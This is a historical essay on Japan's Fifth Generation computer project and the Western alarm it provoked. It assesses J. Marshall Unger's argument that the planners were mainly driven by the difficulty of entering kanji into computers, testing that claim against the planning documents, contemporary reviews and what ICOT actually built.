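# J. Marshall Unger's "The Fifth Generation Fallacy" and the misreading of a rival's AI ambitions

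## Japan's Fifth Generation project and the Western alarm

In 1982 the Japanese government began the Fifth Generation project, a programme to develop computers that reason from stored knowledge. In 1983 the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck presented the project as a bid for world industrial leadership. In 1987 J. Marshall Unger, an American linguist who specialises in Japanese and its writing system, answered in *The Fifth Generation Fallacy* that the planners were trying to make computers cope with written Japanese. All three were outsiders inferring Japanese officials' motives, though Feigenbaum knew some of the people involved.

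### The plan

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) presented the project in October 1981 at a four-day conference in Tokyo, with observers from fifteen countries. Engineers had defined earlier computer generations by their components (vacuum tubes, then transistors, integrated circuits and microprocessors), but MITI defined the fifth by what the machine would do. The ten-year plan allotted three years to initial research, four to building subsystems and three to a working prototype. In 1982 MITI and the Japanese computer companies founded the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo to do the work. Its leader, Kazuhiro Fuchi, came from a government laboratory and borrowed about forty researchers under 35 from the companies for three years at a time.

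ICOT chose logic programming, in which the programmer writes down facts and rules as logical statements and the computer answers a question by looking for a proof of the answer from those statements. For example, given a list of parents and their children and a rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can find the grandparents without step-by-step instructions. In its statement of purpose, *Aim of the Project*, ICOT made this kind of inference from stored knowledge the core function of future computing. The planners wanted parallel hardware, in which many processors work at once, to perform between 100 million and one billion inferences (single steps of reasoning) per second. An ordinary workstation at the time performed about 100,000.

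They hoped that such machines would translate between languages and hold spoken conversations with their users. Some of the Japanese publicity went much further and supplied Western alarmists with grand language. Tohru Moto-oka of the University of Tokyo, the project's titular head, promised that fifth-generation computers would take over physical labour and that "distortions in values will be eliminated".

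The money was more modest. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, puts the planned funding at $500 million, or roughly ¥120 billion at the 1982 exchange rate. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts actual spending at ¥54.15 billion, or $416.54 million, and the IPSJ Computer Museum gives about ¥54 billion over eleven years. Counts that run to 1994 reach a little under ¥57 billion, converted to about $320 million. In yen, Japan probably spent less than half of what it had planned. Ishikawa's dollar figure seems fairly close to the plan mostly because the yen rose, from nearly 250 to the dollar in 1982 to about 130 in his conversion. IBM alone spent about $1.5 billion on research and development in 1982, three times the project's planned budget for the whole decade.

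### The case for alarm

In *The Fifth Generation: Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Computer Challenge to the World* (1983), Feigenbaum and McCorduck argued that data, information and knowledge were overtaking material resources as the source of national income, a change they called a "New Wealth of Nations". Japan has few natural resources, so in their view it had to dominate the existing computer industry and build a knowledge industry on top of it. In a passage that Creative Computing (1984) printed for home-computer users, they wrote that the Japanese planned to package and sell knowledge "the way other nations package and sell energy, food, or manufactured goods". By this logic, Japan's national programme for reasoning machines could only be an attempt to become the world's dominant industrial power.

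Feigenbaum and McCorduck warned that if the attempt succeeded, the United States would be left as "the first great postindustrial agrarian society". They called for a large national project in response, which they said defence also required. They pointed to recent air battles in which Israel had shot down seventy-nine Syrian aircraft without a loss, largely through skilled electronic battle management. They predicted that computers would do that work in future, and said America could not let the technology go to a country with a "casual attitude toward secrecy".

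The weakest step in this argument is the inference from what Japan needed to what MITI intended. A country may need industrial leadership and still start a particular research programme for smaller reasons. But the call for a response did not depend entirely on that inference. If the machines had worked as advertised and Japanese firms had been first to sell them, American firms would have lost ground whatever the planners intended.

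It also seemed plausible in 1983 that Japan would overtake the American computer industry. Japanese cars and consumer electronics had already overtaken their American rivals, and MITI was credited with organising the country's post-war growth. The US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, collected the trade figures in *Foreign Information Technology Research and Development* (1985). American imports of Japanese computers rose by 88 per cent in 1982, to $729 million. Between 1970 and 1981 the Japanese share of US patents in information technology rose from 6 to 19 per cent, while the American-owned share fell from 76 to 58. The United States still had a large lead. Its computer production in 1982 was worth $33.6 billion against Japan's $7.2 billion (a figure that leaves out parts), and its computer exports were worth nearly four times its imports. The Office also warned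 against crediting success in the market to research alone.

Distrust of Japanese trade practice added to the alarm. MITI invited foreign academics to take part in the project and described it as research for the good of mankind. Keliher (1987), whose doctoral thesis *Policy-Making in Information Technology* draws on sixty-one interviews, reports that people in the computer industry abroad took the invitation as an attempt to exploit foreign ideas and to distract critics from dumping and closed Japanese markets, which left MITI with little it could say to reassure them.

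### The Western programmes

Four large research programmes that took shape in the West in these years had quite different origins, though histories of computing often list them together as answers to Japan.

The European Community's programme, ESPRIT, owed the least to the Fifth Generation project. Garvey gives its budget as $1.5 billion over five years. Keliher traces ESPRIT to 1979, when Viscount Davignon, the European commissioner for industry, began to bring twelve large manufacturers together. Their final proposal went to the Community's Council in May 1982, well over a year before the Americans published their plan, which conflicts with Garvey's claim that the size of the American programme inspired ESPRIT. Davignon was already worried about the market share of Japanese and American firms two years before the Tokyo conference. International rivalry may still have helped get the final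 budget approved.

Britain's Alvey programme grew out of a domestic funding dispute and concern about Japan. In September 1981 the engineering board of the Science and Engineering Research Council proposed to cut funds for microelectronics research by a quarter over five years. Laurence Clarke of the electronics company GEC and David Thomas of the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory decided to fight the cut by proposing a large national programme along the lines of ESPRIT. A month later six British observers went to Tokyo and came home convinced that the Japanese were serious about a wholly new kind of computing. In January 1982 Clarke chaired a four-day workshop at which the observers and others sketched a £250 million programme centred on artificial intelligence. According to Keliher, the original dispute over funds became part of a national response to Japan.

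Officials then gave only the second account. In Hansard (1982), the record of Parliament, a minister answers a question about fifth-generation technology by announcing a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom. Alvey (1983), in *UK response to the 'fifth generation'*, likewise says that the government appointed the committee in response to the Japanese programme. On 28 April 1983 ministers accepted a five-year programme of £350 million, about £200 million of it public money. When a peer asked how much Japan was spending, Lord Trefgarne, speaking for the government, had no reliable figures beyond those in Alvey's report, but he was sure that the sum was "fairly substantial" (Hansard, 1983). The lobby for more research money would have existed without the Japanese programme, but it seems unlikely that it would have won so much from a government that had come to office opposed to picking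 industrial winners. Treleaven's *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* counts the change in how governments organised research as the project's major impact outside Japan. Treleaven was writing for ICOT and so had some reason to find a large effect, but Keliher's interviews also suggest one in Britain.

In the United States, computer and chip manufacturers founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) in January 1983 to do joint research. By 1985 it had twenty-one members and a research budget of nearly $70 million. Garvey describes MCC as a reaction to Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book, but the companies had come together in late 1982, before the book was out. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, explain it as an attempt to gain the advantages of Japan's government-industry consortia without direct state intervention. On that account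 Japan was a cause of MCC, but the companies feared a way of organising research that Japan had used for years, of which the Fifth Generation project was the latest example.

The Strategic Computing Initiative is the most revealing of the four. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, spent an extra $1 billion on it between 1983 and 1993. In its plan, *Strategic Computing* (28 October 1983), the agency asked for $50 million, $95 million and $150 million for the first three years and expected to spend about $600 million over five. The plan's summary does not mention Japan. DARPA's managers cited recent technical advances and military problems to justify the spending, such as a radar that lost track of four aircraft when they suddenly flew apart.

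Roland and Shiman report that DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, and Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office, had visited Japan and come back believing that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong path. Many in Congress believed the opposite, partly because Feigenbaum had testified there. In April 1983 a senior committee aide told Cooper, "Look what they have done to us in the automotive industry," and urged DARPA to spend substantially more than the $50 million it wanted. Cooper used this fear of Japan when he made his case to Congress. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he said later, adding that he had done so "unabashedly" in private talks with members. President Reagan signed the appropriation on 8 December 1983.

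Cooper's admission deserves some suspicion, since he made it years afterwards, when nobody feared the project any longer. Garvey observes that many Americans later claimed to have seen through the threat all along. But the plan's summary, which dates from 1983, does not mention Japan, and this agrees with Cooper's account. Most likely, DARPA wanted the programme for its own reasons and Japan made it easier to sell, though the fear in Congress seems to have been sincere.

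### Doubts at the time

Other computer scientists objected at once. Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had written the early conversation program ELIZA, reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books in October 1983. He noted that two founders of artificial intelligence, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, had announced in 1958 that the world already had "machines that think, that learn and that create". Weizenbaum argued that the Japanese had little left to do by the standard Simon and Newell must have been using. But if words such as "judgment" and "understanding" kept their usual meanings, he thought full success was very unlikely. He expected some remarkable Japanese hardware, but nothing radically ahead of American designs.

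Weizenbaum also looked at who was raising the alarm and why. Feigenbaum had co-founded two companies that sold artificial intelligence software. He and McCorduck wrote that there were compelling reasons besides defence for an American project, but Weizenbaum found none in the forty pages that followed. Feigenbaum's financial interest does not refute his argument, and Weizenbaum's own hostility to military research affects his whole review. Weizenbaum's point about 1958 is stronger because it bears on the evidence. A forecast that had failed for twenty-five years needed more support than a ministry's announcement.

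John McCarthy, Feigenbaum's colleague at Stanford and another founder of artificial intelligence, separated the project's two goals in a review for the magazine *Reason*. He considered building parallel machines for logic programming a straightforward engineering task and had little doubt that ICOT would succeed. Giving computers common sense, however, depended on scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. When McCarthy visited ICOT and asked who was working on common sense, his own speciality, he was told "no-one". He noted that the project's forty people made up a tiny part of Japan's computer research, though the number was due to grow, and he objected to talk of a battle to the death in which only one country's computer industry could survive. He agreed that American industry had serious weaknesses, and he recommended funding researchers' own proposals because he thought a unified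 government plan would favour whichever group had the best political skills.

Threat inflation means presenting a rival's aims or abilities as more dangerous than the available evidence supports. Evidence about Japan's abilities was available in 1983, and McCarthy got some by visiting ICOT and asking a question. Japan's aims were harder to establish. McCarthy thought the project was an attempt to break the habit of copying foreign technology and produce Japan's own share of innovations, a motive that neither Feigenbaum and McCorduck nor Unger attributed to it.

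## Unger's argument that the project was about writing Japanese

In *The Fifth Generation Fallacy* (1987), Unger argued that the planners were motivated by a problem every Japanese office faced, the difficulty of getting ordinary written Japanese into a computer. He taught Japanese at the University of Hawaii and had worked on the problem himself. Ohio State University's page for the book lists his papers on editing Japanese text on PLATO, an American teaching computer, and on a code for typing kanji. He argued that kanji made computers slow and expensive to use, and that the Japanese would not give kanji up even inside the machine, so the planners put their hopes in computers that could understand language.

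### Kanji on the computers of the 1980s

Written Japanese mixes kanji with the two sets of kana. Writers generally use kanji for nouns and for the stems of verbs and adjectives, and kana for grammatical endings and foreign loanwords. Most kanji have at least two readings, one descended from Chinese and one that is a native Japanese word with the same meaning. *Aspects of the Japanese Writing System* (Seeley, Backhouse and colleagues, 1984) gives the example of the kanji for "east", which is read *higashi* as a word by itself but *tō* in *Tōkyō*, "eastern capital". The reader has to choose from context. Dozens of kanji can also share one reading, so the sound alone may not identify the kanji.

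Unger's article in the same collection, "Japanese Orthography in the Computer Age", listed nine difficulties that kanji cause for computers. The Japanese industrial standard called for two sets of roughly 3,000 kanji each, publishers kept thousands more, and a writer could always introduce another, so programmers could never finalize the list. Computers rely on sorted lists to find things, but kanji have no simple alphabetical order, so a program cannot sort names in kanji as easily as it sorts English names by comparing letters. Most kanji are also rare. In a week of news-agency text from 1971, kanji made up 46 per cent of all characters but 87 per cent of the distinct characters, so a machine had to store a very large number of kanji that it used only occasionally.

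In 1984 Unger thought engineers could already store and print kanji well enough and would do it more cheaply in future. The obstacle was input, because someone still had to specify which of several thousand characters came next.

### Shape, sound or code

Unger classified input methods by what the user gives the machine. In "inscriptive" input, the user gives it the character's shape, either by drawing the character on a tablet or by scanning it from a page, and the computer looks for a match among stored patterns. Recognition was hard because many kanji differ by a single element, and even a perfect tablet could be no faster than handwriting.

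In "transcriptive" input, or kana-to-kanji conversion, the user types the sound in kana or Latin letters and the software proposes kanji. The big Japanese manufacturers were already selling this. Unger put its top speed at 50 to 60 characters a minute, though some makers claimed more. Typists copying a document had to keep looking away from it to pick the right kanji on the screen.

In "descriptive" input, each character has its own code or position. The user either touches the character on a large tablet that shows every character or types a short code on an ordinary keyboard. Most designers based these codes on the character's shape or reading to make them easy to remember. Such codes are often ambiguous, and reported speeds on small keyboards did not exceed 120 characters a minute.

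Hisao Yamada, a computer scientist at the University of Tokyo, objected to the memory aids because a typist who stops to think about a character loses the rhythm of touch typing. Hiraga, Ono and Yamada (1980), in *An Assignment of Key-Codes for a Japanese Character Keyboard*, proposed codes with no meaning. Thirty keys give 900 possible pairs, and the 900 most common characters cover about 95 per cent of newspaper text. They gave the most common characters the easiest pairs, preferably a right-hand stroke followed by a left-hand one. A rarer character took six strokes: a pair to mark it as rarer, then the codes of two common characters that resembled parts of it. Typists were to learn the common codes as finger movements, as telegraph operators learn Morse.

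Unger expected this method to reach 200 characters a minute or more. Experienced English typists often exceed 100 words a minute, which at five strokes a word is 500 strokes, enough for 250 characters at two strokes each. But this was a forecast, since Hiraga and colleagues had not yet trained anybody on their code. In their computer simulation, the strokes alternated between the hands far more regularly than in English typing. They also had learning curves from other Japanese keyboards, on which people gained speed about as quickly as American high-school students learning to type. These results were good evidence that arbitrary codes could be fast, but did not establish that they were faster than every alternative.

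Yamada's keyboard also complicates Unger's case. It needed only cheap, familiar technology, so a Japanese company willing to train its typists for a few months could have had fast input without artificial intelligence. The keyboard could not serve managers, engineers and others who typed occasionally. If the planners needed intelligent machines to solve the input problem, they needed them for these untrained users.

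### Why conversion seemed to require understanding

The sentence *Kisha no kisha wa kisha de kisha shita* ("A reporter from your company returned to the office by train") is a stock example in Japanese computing of the difficulty with typing by sound. Aoyama Gakuin University's *Japanology A* course calls it "famous". *Kisha* appears four times, each time with a different meaning and different kanji: 貴社 "your company", 記者 "reporter", 汽車 "train" and 帰社 "return to the office".

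With four candidates in each of four places, the software has 256 possible sentences to choose from. Grammar reduces these to 64, because *shita* ("did") has to follow an action and only "return to the office" is one. But *de* can mark either a means or a place, so "by train" and "at your company" both fit before the verb. *No* works roughly like an English possessive, so the subject could grammatically be your company's reporter or the reporter's train. People choose correctly because they know that newspapers employ reporters and that trains do not return to an office.

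Unger thought that no program could be given enough rules to supply this knowledge. According to Hannas (1988), in *Reviews (I)*, Unger held that conversion could never be fully automatic, because the choice of kanji depends on meanings that the sounds do not specify. On this view, a computer that always chose correctly would have to understand the text. Michiyuki Uenohara, a senior vice-president of the electronics company NEC, hoped that talking to computers would cancel Japan's disadvantage. Unger answered that speech would not help, because a microphone gives the machine the same ambiguous sounds as a keyboard, plus noise that it has to filter out.

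The example is contrived, since ordinary prose rarely packs so many homonyms together. It shows that grammar is not enough, but not that the machine must understand the text. A program might instead record which words usually occur together and leave the user to correct the remaining mistakes. Unger knew that some programs already used word frequencies and simple grammatical analysis, but he expected that users would still have to do a lot of checking. Harold Somers (1988), reviewing *The Fifth Generation Fallacy* in the journal Computational Linguistics, thought he underrated these techniques. Somers worked on machine translation in Manchester and had recently spent fifteen months in Japanese laboratories, where he saw systems that often offered only one candidate. I think the main question is how good conversion had to be. Unger was probably right that 1980s methods could not make it perfect,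 but a word processor could sell well with software that was right most of the time.

### The cost, and the cheap way out

In 1984 Unger estimated that offices that kept to kanji and the existing input methods would process information about half as fast as the rest of the industrialised world. Hannas reports that in the book Unger also blamed kanji for laborious filing and indexing, poor library catalogues and the slow growth of the software industry. Without general standards for handling the script, he argued, customers expected computer manufacturers to supply the programs too. In Hannas's summary, the final chapter presents the Fifth Generation project as a remedy for the resulting low productivity of white-collar workers.

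The typing speeds are not enough to support this step. Offices can be inefficient for many reasons, including some that have little to do with kanji. Somers mentions that older managers liked to give secretaries handwritten documents because it underlined their rank. He also objects that Unger's comparison of computer prices left out cheap word processors and expensive personal computers, and that Unger gave no Western figure to compare with the statistic that only 2 per cent of Japanese could operate a computer.

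Unger's remedy was for companies to type and store their data in Latin letters and use kanji only where the output required them, as in typesetting or lists of names. In *The Price of Tradition*, the book's third chapter, he wrote that any native speaker could learn to romanize Japanese this way in a few hours and that the equipment would cost next to nothing. A romanized file would contain *kisha* four times and leave the reader to work out the sense. That saves the typist trouble but discards information. Somers pointed out that a user who chooses the kanji has already resolved ambiguities that a translation program would otherwise face.

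Unger had to explain why hardly anyone in Japan wanted romanization if it was so cheap. The linguist Roy Andrew Miller had suggested that Japan made its language into a new national myth after its defeat in 1945. Unger rejected this because the dates do not fit. Societies for romanization and for writing entirely in kana had been active before the war, in a far more conservative political climate, and the strongest believers in the uniqueness of Japanese included people too young to remember the surrender.

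Unger blamed the schools instead. In 1946 the government limited the kanji in general use to 1,850, and soon afterwards it extended compulsory education from six years to nine. By 1974 more than 90 per cent of pupils were finishing high school. The reformers had intended the list as a maximum, but it became the minimum for anyone who hoped to enter a good university or get a good job. *Computers and Japanese Literacy*, a lecture published in English in 1988, estimated that no more than a fifth of young people had reached that standard before the war. Now almost everyone had to try, and people who had spent years learning kanji did not want to hear that they could do without them.

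Schooling also spread what Unger called the Ideographic Myth, the belief that kanji express meanings directly, without passing through language. He mainly criticized the linguist Takao Suzuki, who argued that kanji make difficult words transparent. The Japanese name for the Aegean consists of the characters for "many", "island" and "sea", and Suzuki said people who had never encountered the word could explain it. Unger replied that the parts of a word show its origin but may mislead about its meaning. For example, Arabic is a Semitic language, but "anti-Semitic" does not mean hostile to Arabs. He also pointed to the educators who had devised braille systems for kanji, although blind readers already had an adequate braille for kana. He thought they did this because knowing kanji had become part of being Japanese.

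### From a public hope to the planners' motive

Unger also linked the Ideographic Myth to "strong AI", by which he meant the theory that all meaning can be reduced to formal rules independent of any particular language. He thought that people who already believe a kanji holds a meaning of its own will readily believe that a computer can store and manipulate meanings. In his rejoinder to Hannas, he called this a major contention of the book. But many American researchers held the same theory without knowing any kanji, and Unger had mocked Feigenbaum for holding it in 1984. The myth may have made strong AI more attractive in Japan, but it is not needed to explain why Japanese computer scientists accepted an idea that was fashionable in their field.

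Inferring the planners' intentions from the public's hopes is harder still. At a 1983 conference in Tokyo on processing text with large character sets, Unger asked several Japanese experts whether solving the kanji problem depended on the Fifth Generation project. In the 1984 article he reported that most saw no connection and thought existing methods needed only refinement. Most of the others said that a fully general solution would require intelligent machines. A few expected difficulties to remain even then, including Tohru Moto-oka, whom Unger described as the project's chief planner. Unger discounted the majority view, partly because many who held it were engineers with products on the market.

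At that stage Unger was arguing mainly that attachment to kanji helped turn the project into "an object of faith". Three years later he went further, writing in a passage quoted by Somers that using kanji freely on computers was "the one technical dream that everyone involved took for granted". Moto-oka's answer fits the earlier version of the argument better. He thought that intelligent machines would leave the input problem unsolved, so he is unlikely to have promoted them chiefly to solve it, though he might still have hoped for some improvement.

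Hannas, who accepted the thesis, acknowledged that the project's leaders had never stated the goal in these terms, but wrote that it could be inferred from their statements and priorities. Somers read the same statements in the final chapter and found calls for computers that untrained people could use, none of which explicitly mentioned kanji. He added that much of the project's work, on vision, speech and the representation of knowledge, had little or nothing to do with kanji. Unger had a partial answer, which was that people seldom mention what they take for granted, and a computer that was easy for a Japanese beginner to use would certainly have to handle kanji. The silence is therefore compatible with his thesis, but equally so with the planners having had something else in mind.

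### The fallacy and the predictions

The book's description on the bookselling site AbeBooks suggests that the fallacy of the title is a Western one, since it says the book reveals that the West "has completely misunderstood Japan's interest in Artificial Intelligence". Unger does attack Feigenbaum and McCorduck in his introduction, and he ends it by warning that the Japanese have "no monopoly on woolly thinking", in a passage quoted in a reader's web notes, *FifthGen*.

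Most of the argument, however, concerns a mistaken Japanese belief that artificial intelligence could save the script by overcoming the difficulties of using it on computers. Elliot Brebner, writing in the Mainichi Daily News in 1988, also took the title to refer to a Japanese mistake, the expectation that the project would produce machines that non-professionals could use without training. Unger's rejoinder also suggests this reading, so the Western misreading seems to be a secondary theme.

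Hannas quotes or summarises the forecasts Unger makes at the end of the book. Unger expected the project to produce "interesting but limited results" in artificial intelligence, as he thought almost all work in the field had done, but he thought it was "guaranteed to fail" as an attack on the kanji problem. If it failed spectacularly, the cost of running a modern society on the traditional script would drive the Japanese to romanization. If manufacturers produced reasonably good conversion at a low price, people would forget how to write kanji by hand, and the script would still give way because it would lose its base of people who could write it. Unger therefore advised anyone who wanted to preserve kanji to give them up on computers, where they were least needed.

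Unger's forecast of failure is compatible with his forecast about cheap conversion, since a device can be useful without understanding anything. But he expected romanization to win whether or not conversion worked, so only the survival of kanji could count against that prediction. Hannas dismissed Unger's concern for the script as "crocodile tears". He predicted that successful software would leave the Japanese with kanji forever, and that any real reform had to come soon or wait a very long time.

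### The quarrel over literacy

Hannas, then at the University of Pennsylvania, was a friendly reviewer. He shared Unger's wish to see kanji replaced and thought the overall thesis came through "unscathed", though he regarded many of the technical problems Unger raised as expensive inconveniences. He saved most of his criticism for *The Price of Tradition*. He accused Unger of arguing both that kanji cause illiteracy and that they are harmful because nearly everyone now becomes literate in them. He also objected to Unger's use of a 1948 survey of about 17,000 people, which found only 6.2 per cent fully literate. Full literacy required answering every question correctly, and the most important skill tested was writing kanji from dictation.

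Unger replied that he had never said kanji cause illiteracy. He was right about his own text, since *The Price of Tradition* plainly states that complete illiteracy was rare. He claimed instead that kanji produce "restricted literacy", in which almost everyone can read and write something but many people cannot read or write all they need to. He added that the survey's questions were very simple and that its Japanese organisers had themselves concluded that most people's literacy was inadequate for a full social life.

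Hannas had a better case when he complained that Unger blamed kanji for youth suicide and trouble in schools. Unger noted that youth suicides peaked between 1955 and 1958 and then fell while more and more pupils faced entrance examinations, and he took this as evidence that examinations were not the main cause. But the number of pupils who had to master kanji was also growing in those years, so the same reasoning counts against his own explanation. In the lecture he suggested that the first pupils to go through the new school system had suffered from exceptional uncertainty, which may be true, but that explanation hardly depends on kanji.

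The rest of the exchange was about whether people learn kanji as arbitrary signs for units of meaning. Unger said they could not, because nobody can memorise a code without a pattern unless it is very small. This is hard to reconcile with his enthusiasm for Yamada's keyboard, whose typists had to learn hundreds of patternless codes, unless finger movements are much easier to remember than other associations.

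In the disputed chapter, an official at Japan's National Institute for Educational Research estimated that people who had completed compulsory schooling could recognise the 1,945 kanji on the list then in force but soon forgot how to write all but about 500. Neither man noticed how much this bears on computers. With kana-to-kanji conversion, users only have to recognise the right character, so most Japanese could use it to write kanji they could no longer write by hand. This may help to explain why they put up with its slowness.

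Somers gave the harshest judgement of the book. He and at least four informed colleagues found its central claim "quite preposterous", and he gave it the Scottish legal verdict of "not proven". He shared Unger's low opinion of Feigenbaum and McCorduck, but thought the planners knew that their goals were too ambitious and expected to achieve many useful things on the way. The general press was kinder. Bob Johnstone recommended the book in the Far Eastern Economic Review as "immensely stimulating", and The New York Times and New Scientist also reviewed it. A Japanese translation, *Konpyûta shakai to kanji*, followed in 1992. Its full title, given on Ohio State University's page for the book, doesn't mention a fallacy and means "Computer society and kanji: the fifth-generation computer as seen by a linguist".

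## What the evidence shows about Japan's aims

The people who ran the Fifth Generation project described it as basic research for the good of society, and the historian Colin Garvey has since agreed. Garvey notes that it was the first of Japan's national computing projects to focus on basic research, and that it had no plans for commercial products. In a 2019 article, Garvey called it open, international and free of military influence and corporate profit motives. This account contradicts Feigenbaum and McCorduck's and is hard to reconcile with Unger's, but it is also an outsider's view of what Japanese officials wanted. All three accounts are best tested against what the planners wrote and what they then worked on.

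### What the planners wrote

In 1979 the Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC), a non-profit body with government and industry backing, set up a committee under Tohru Moto-oka to decide what computers Japan would need in the 1990s. A division of MITI organised the work. The members came from universities, government laboratories, a bank and the main computer manufacturers, including Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC and Toshiba. JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981) gives the committee's findings in English. The committee wanted computers to do four things for Japanese society:

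- raise productivity where it had stalled, as in farming, fishing, distribution, public services and office work
- help Japan "meet international competition" and contribute to international cooperation
- save energy and raw materials
- support an ageing population, for example through better medical information systems and lifelong education

Written Japanese falls under the first aim. The committee named document processing as an area of low productivity, and its description of the future office began with "Japanized office automation capable of processing the Japanese language in a natural way". Unger was therefore right that the planners connected the project with the trouble Japanese offices had with written Japanese. But the other items in the description (image and speech handling, expert advice, and databases for managers) could have appeared in an American plan.

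Under the second aim, the committee argued that because Japan had little land or energy but a highly educated workforce, it should develop information as a resource "comparable to food and energy" and promote knowledge-based industries. Feigenbaum and McCorduck made nearly the same argument, including the comparison with food and energy. Feigenbaum gave an invited keynote at the Tokyo conference in 1981 and may well have taken the idea from the planners. The Japanese already hoped to build a knowledge industry, but he and McCorduck presented this wish to compete as a plan to dominate.

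The committee also wrote repeatedly about leadership. It said that Japan had become an economic power and should set its own research goals instead of trying to catch up with more advanced countries. The project would give Japan a leading role in computer technology, help its computer industry, provide the country with "bargaining power" and fulfil a rich country's duty to invest in new fields. KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat*, an online history that summarises several of the project's later documents, draws the same motive from the ten-year overview that Takashi Kurozumi of ICOT wrote in 1992: the early committees had moved from catching up towards original and risky research. John McCarthy had suggested much the same in 1983, and his explanation fits the documents better than any other outside explanation.

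These passages are awkward for Garvey. A ministry of trade and industry can pay for basic research without planning any products and still expect its companies to profit later. In *The Next Generation Computer*, Evan Donahue of the University of Tokyo also describes the project as an attempt to overtake the American computer industry, although he thinks American visitors failed to see how its goals differed from their own.

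Garvey has better evidence for openness. In 1982 the Israeli computer scientist Ehud Shapiro visited ICOT and invented the programming language Concurrent Prolog there. ICOT published it as one of its first technical reports and redirected its own work because of it. An institute that only wanted to extract foreign ideas would hardly have published them for competitors to read.

### The software shortage and the chip surplus

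In 1984 H. Kinoshita, who headed MITI's bureau for machinery and information industries, gave a more practical reason for the project. According to KubeDojo, he told that year's conference in Tokyo that computers were spreading through the economy so fast that Japan would face a large shortage of software workers by 1990. JIPDEC had made the same complaint in 1981, saying that software had come to cost more to develop than hardware. The committee's ideal was a computer that could write its own program from a description in ordinary language.

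The committee used the term "software crisis", which was already common in the West, and gave causes that applied everywhere. Companies had accumulated so many programs for existing machines that they could not easily change the machines' design. Unger blamed kanji for the weakness of the Japanese software industry and could count the crisis as support, but an American company with no kanji to process had the same problem.

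Brian Gaines, a computer scientist in Canada, offered another explanation in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing* in 1984. He argued that manufacturers would soon be able to make more powerful chips than professional users could absorb, that only consumers could buy the surplus, and that they would need computers anyone could use. Hajime Karatsu, who chaired ICOT's committee on social needs, came from the consumer electronics company Matsushita. He had told the 1981 conference that in future "the machine itself will come to follow the order issued by man".

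Gaines inferred this motive from the economics of chips, and JIPDEC discusses denser chips mainly as a technical opportunity, so his explanation is no better established than Unger's. It still weakens one of Unger's inferences. Unger took calls for computers that untrained people could use as evidence of a concern with kanji, but a chip maker in any country would have wanted such computers.

### How much of the work concerned kanji

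The committee divided the research into twenty-six themes in seven groups:

| Group | Themes | What they covered |
|---|---|---|
| Basic applications | 5 | Translation, question answering, speech, images, problem solving |
| Basic software | 3 | Inference, knowledge bases, the user interface |
| New machine designs | 6 | Logic programming machines and other alternatives to existing computers |
| Distributed systems | 5 | Networks, databases, fast calculation, input and output equipment |
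| Chips | 2 | Chip architecture and software for designing chips |
| System design | 4 | Automatic programming, design of knowledge bases and large systems |
| Support | 1 | Tools for the researchers |

The theme on input and output equipment covers kanji, along with pictures and speech. The committee's intermediate target was a display and input unit for 3,000 to 4,000 characters in several typefaces. The final version was to accept kanji together with speech, convert kana to kanji and back, and have "meaning comprehension". This is the machine Unger said the planners hoped for, a converter that understands the text.

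The passage supports Unger by providing the kind of explicit mention of kanji that Somers had found missing from his quotations. But since the planners were willing to name kanji conversion here, it is harder to argue that they left it unmentioned elsewhere because they took it for granted. They also made it only one part of one theme out of twenty-six. Four other themes concerned language (translation, question answering, speech and the user interface), but most of that work would have been just as necessary for English.

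The number of themes is only a rough guide to effort, since some cost far more than others. The committee's priorities are more informative, as it called research on basic software the "nucleus" of the project and intended the applications to grow out of it. ICOT's November 1984 report on its first three years (ICOT 1984) had one chapter each on the project's philosophy, its plans, parallel machines and basic software, and two on a machine for logical inference. None of the six chapter titles mentions Japanese or kanji.

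ICOT's director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, also gave an account of the project that had little to do with writing. KubeDojo reports that he described it as neither an artificial intelligence project nor an expert-system project, though it was close to both. He was interested in logic programming as a link between parallel hardware and programs that use knowledge. Fuchi later recalled that the early publicity had been sensational. That recollection is somewhat convenient for the head of a project that fell short, because the planners had themselves promised near-human intelligence. But his technical description agrees with what ICOT was doing in 1984.

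For a project about kanji, improving the conversion software that Japanese manufacturers already sold would have been a much more direct approach than building inference machines. A defender of Unger might say that the project began with inference machines because a computer has to reason before it can understand Japanese. That is possible, but almost any research in artificial intelligence would then count as research on kanji.

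Kanji were probably a minor motive among several. Garvey overstates their importance in his caption to a photograph of an early Toshiba word processor, which says that better Japanese-language interfaces were a major goal of the project. The planners mainly wanted Japan to do original research and lead in computing, and they justified the expense by citing benefits for productivity, software and society. The preliminary report is limited as evidence because JIPDEC wrote it in English for foreigners, who had little reason to care about Japanese word processing. The committee's Japanese papers might give kanji more prominence, but ICOT's later choice of work makes it unlikely that kanji were the main aim.

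### What the project produced

ICOT began by running the logic programming language Prolog on existing computers, then built its own workstations. By 1992 it had five parallel inference machines, an operating system for them and a new language, KL1, in which it tried to write everything. It also produced a database system and programs for legal reasoning and proving theorems. These were real results, but they fell far short of the computer the committee had specified in 1981, which was to translate 100,000 words with 90 per cent accuracy.

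Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* reproduces the New York Times report of 5 June 1992 on the project's end. According to the newspaper, the project had missed many of its goals and failed to produce technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. Fuchi told the newspaper that critics had once called the project reckless and now complained that it had "failed to achieve such grand goals".

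The planners' bet on parallel hardware was reasonable, but it failed. In 1981 they argued that the speed of light would limit how fast single processors could become, so future computers would need many processors working together. The limit was real but further off than they expected. Ordinary processors kept getting faster throughout the 1980s, and commercial workstations soon outperformed ICOT's specialised ones at a lower price. Parallel processing became standard in the 2000s, when single processors did become hard to speed up, long after the project had ended.

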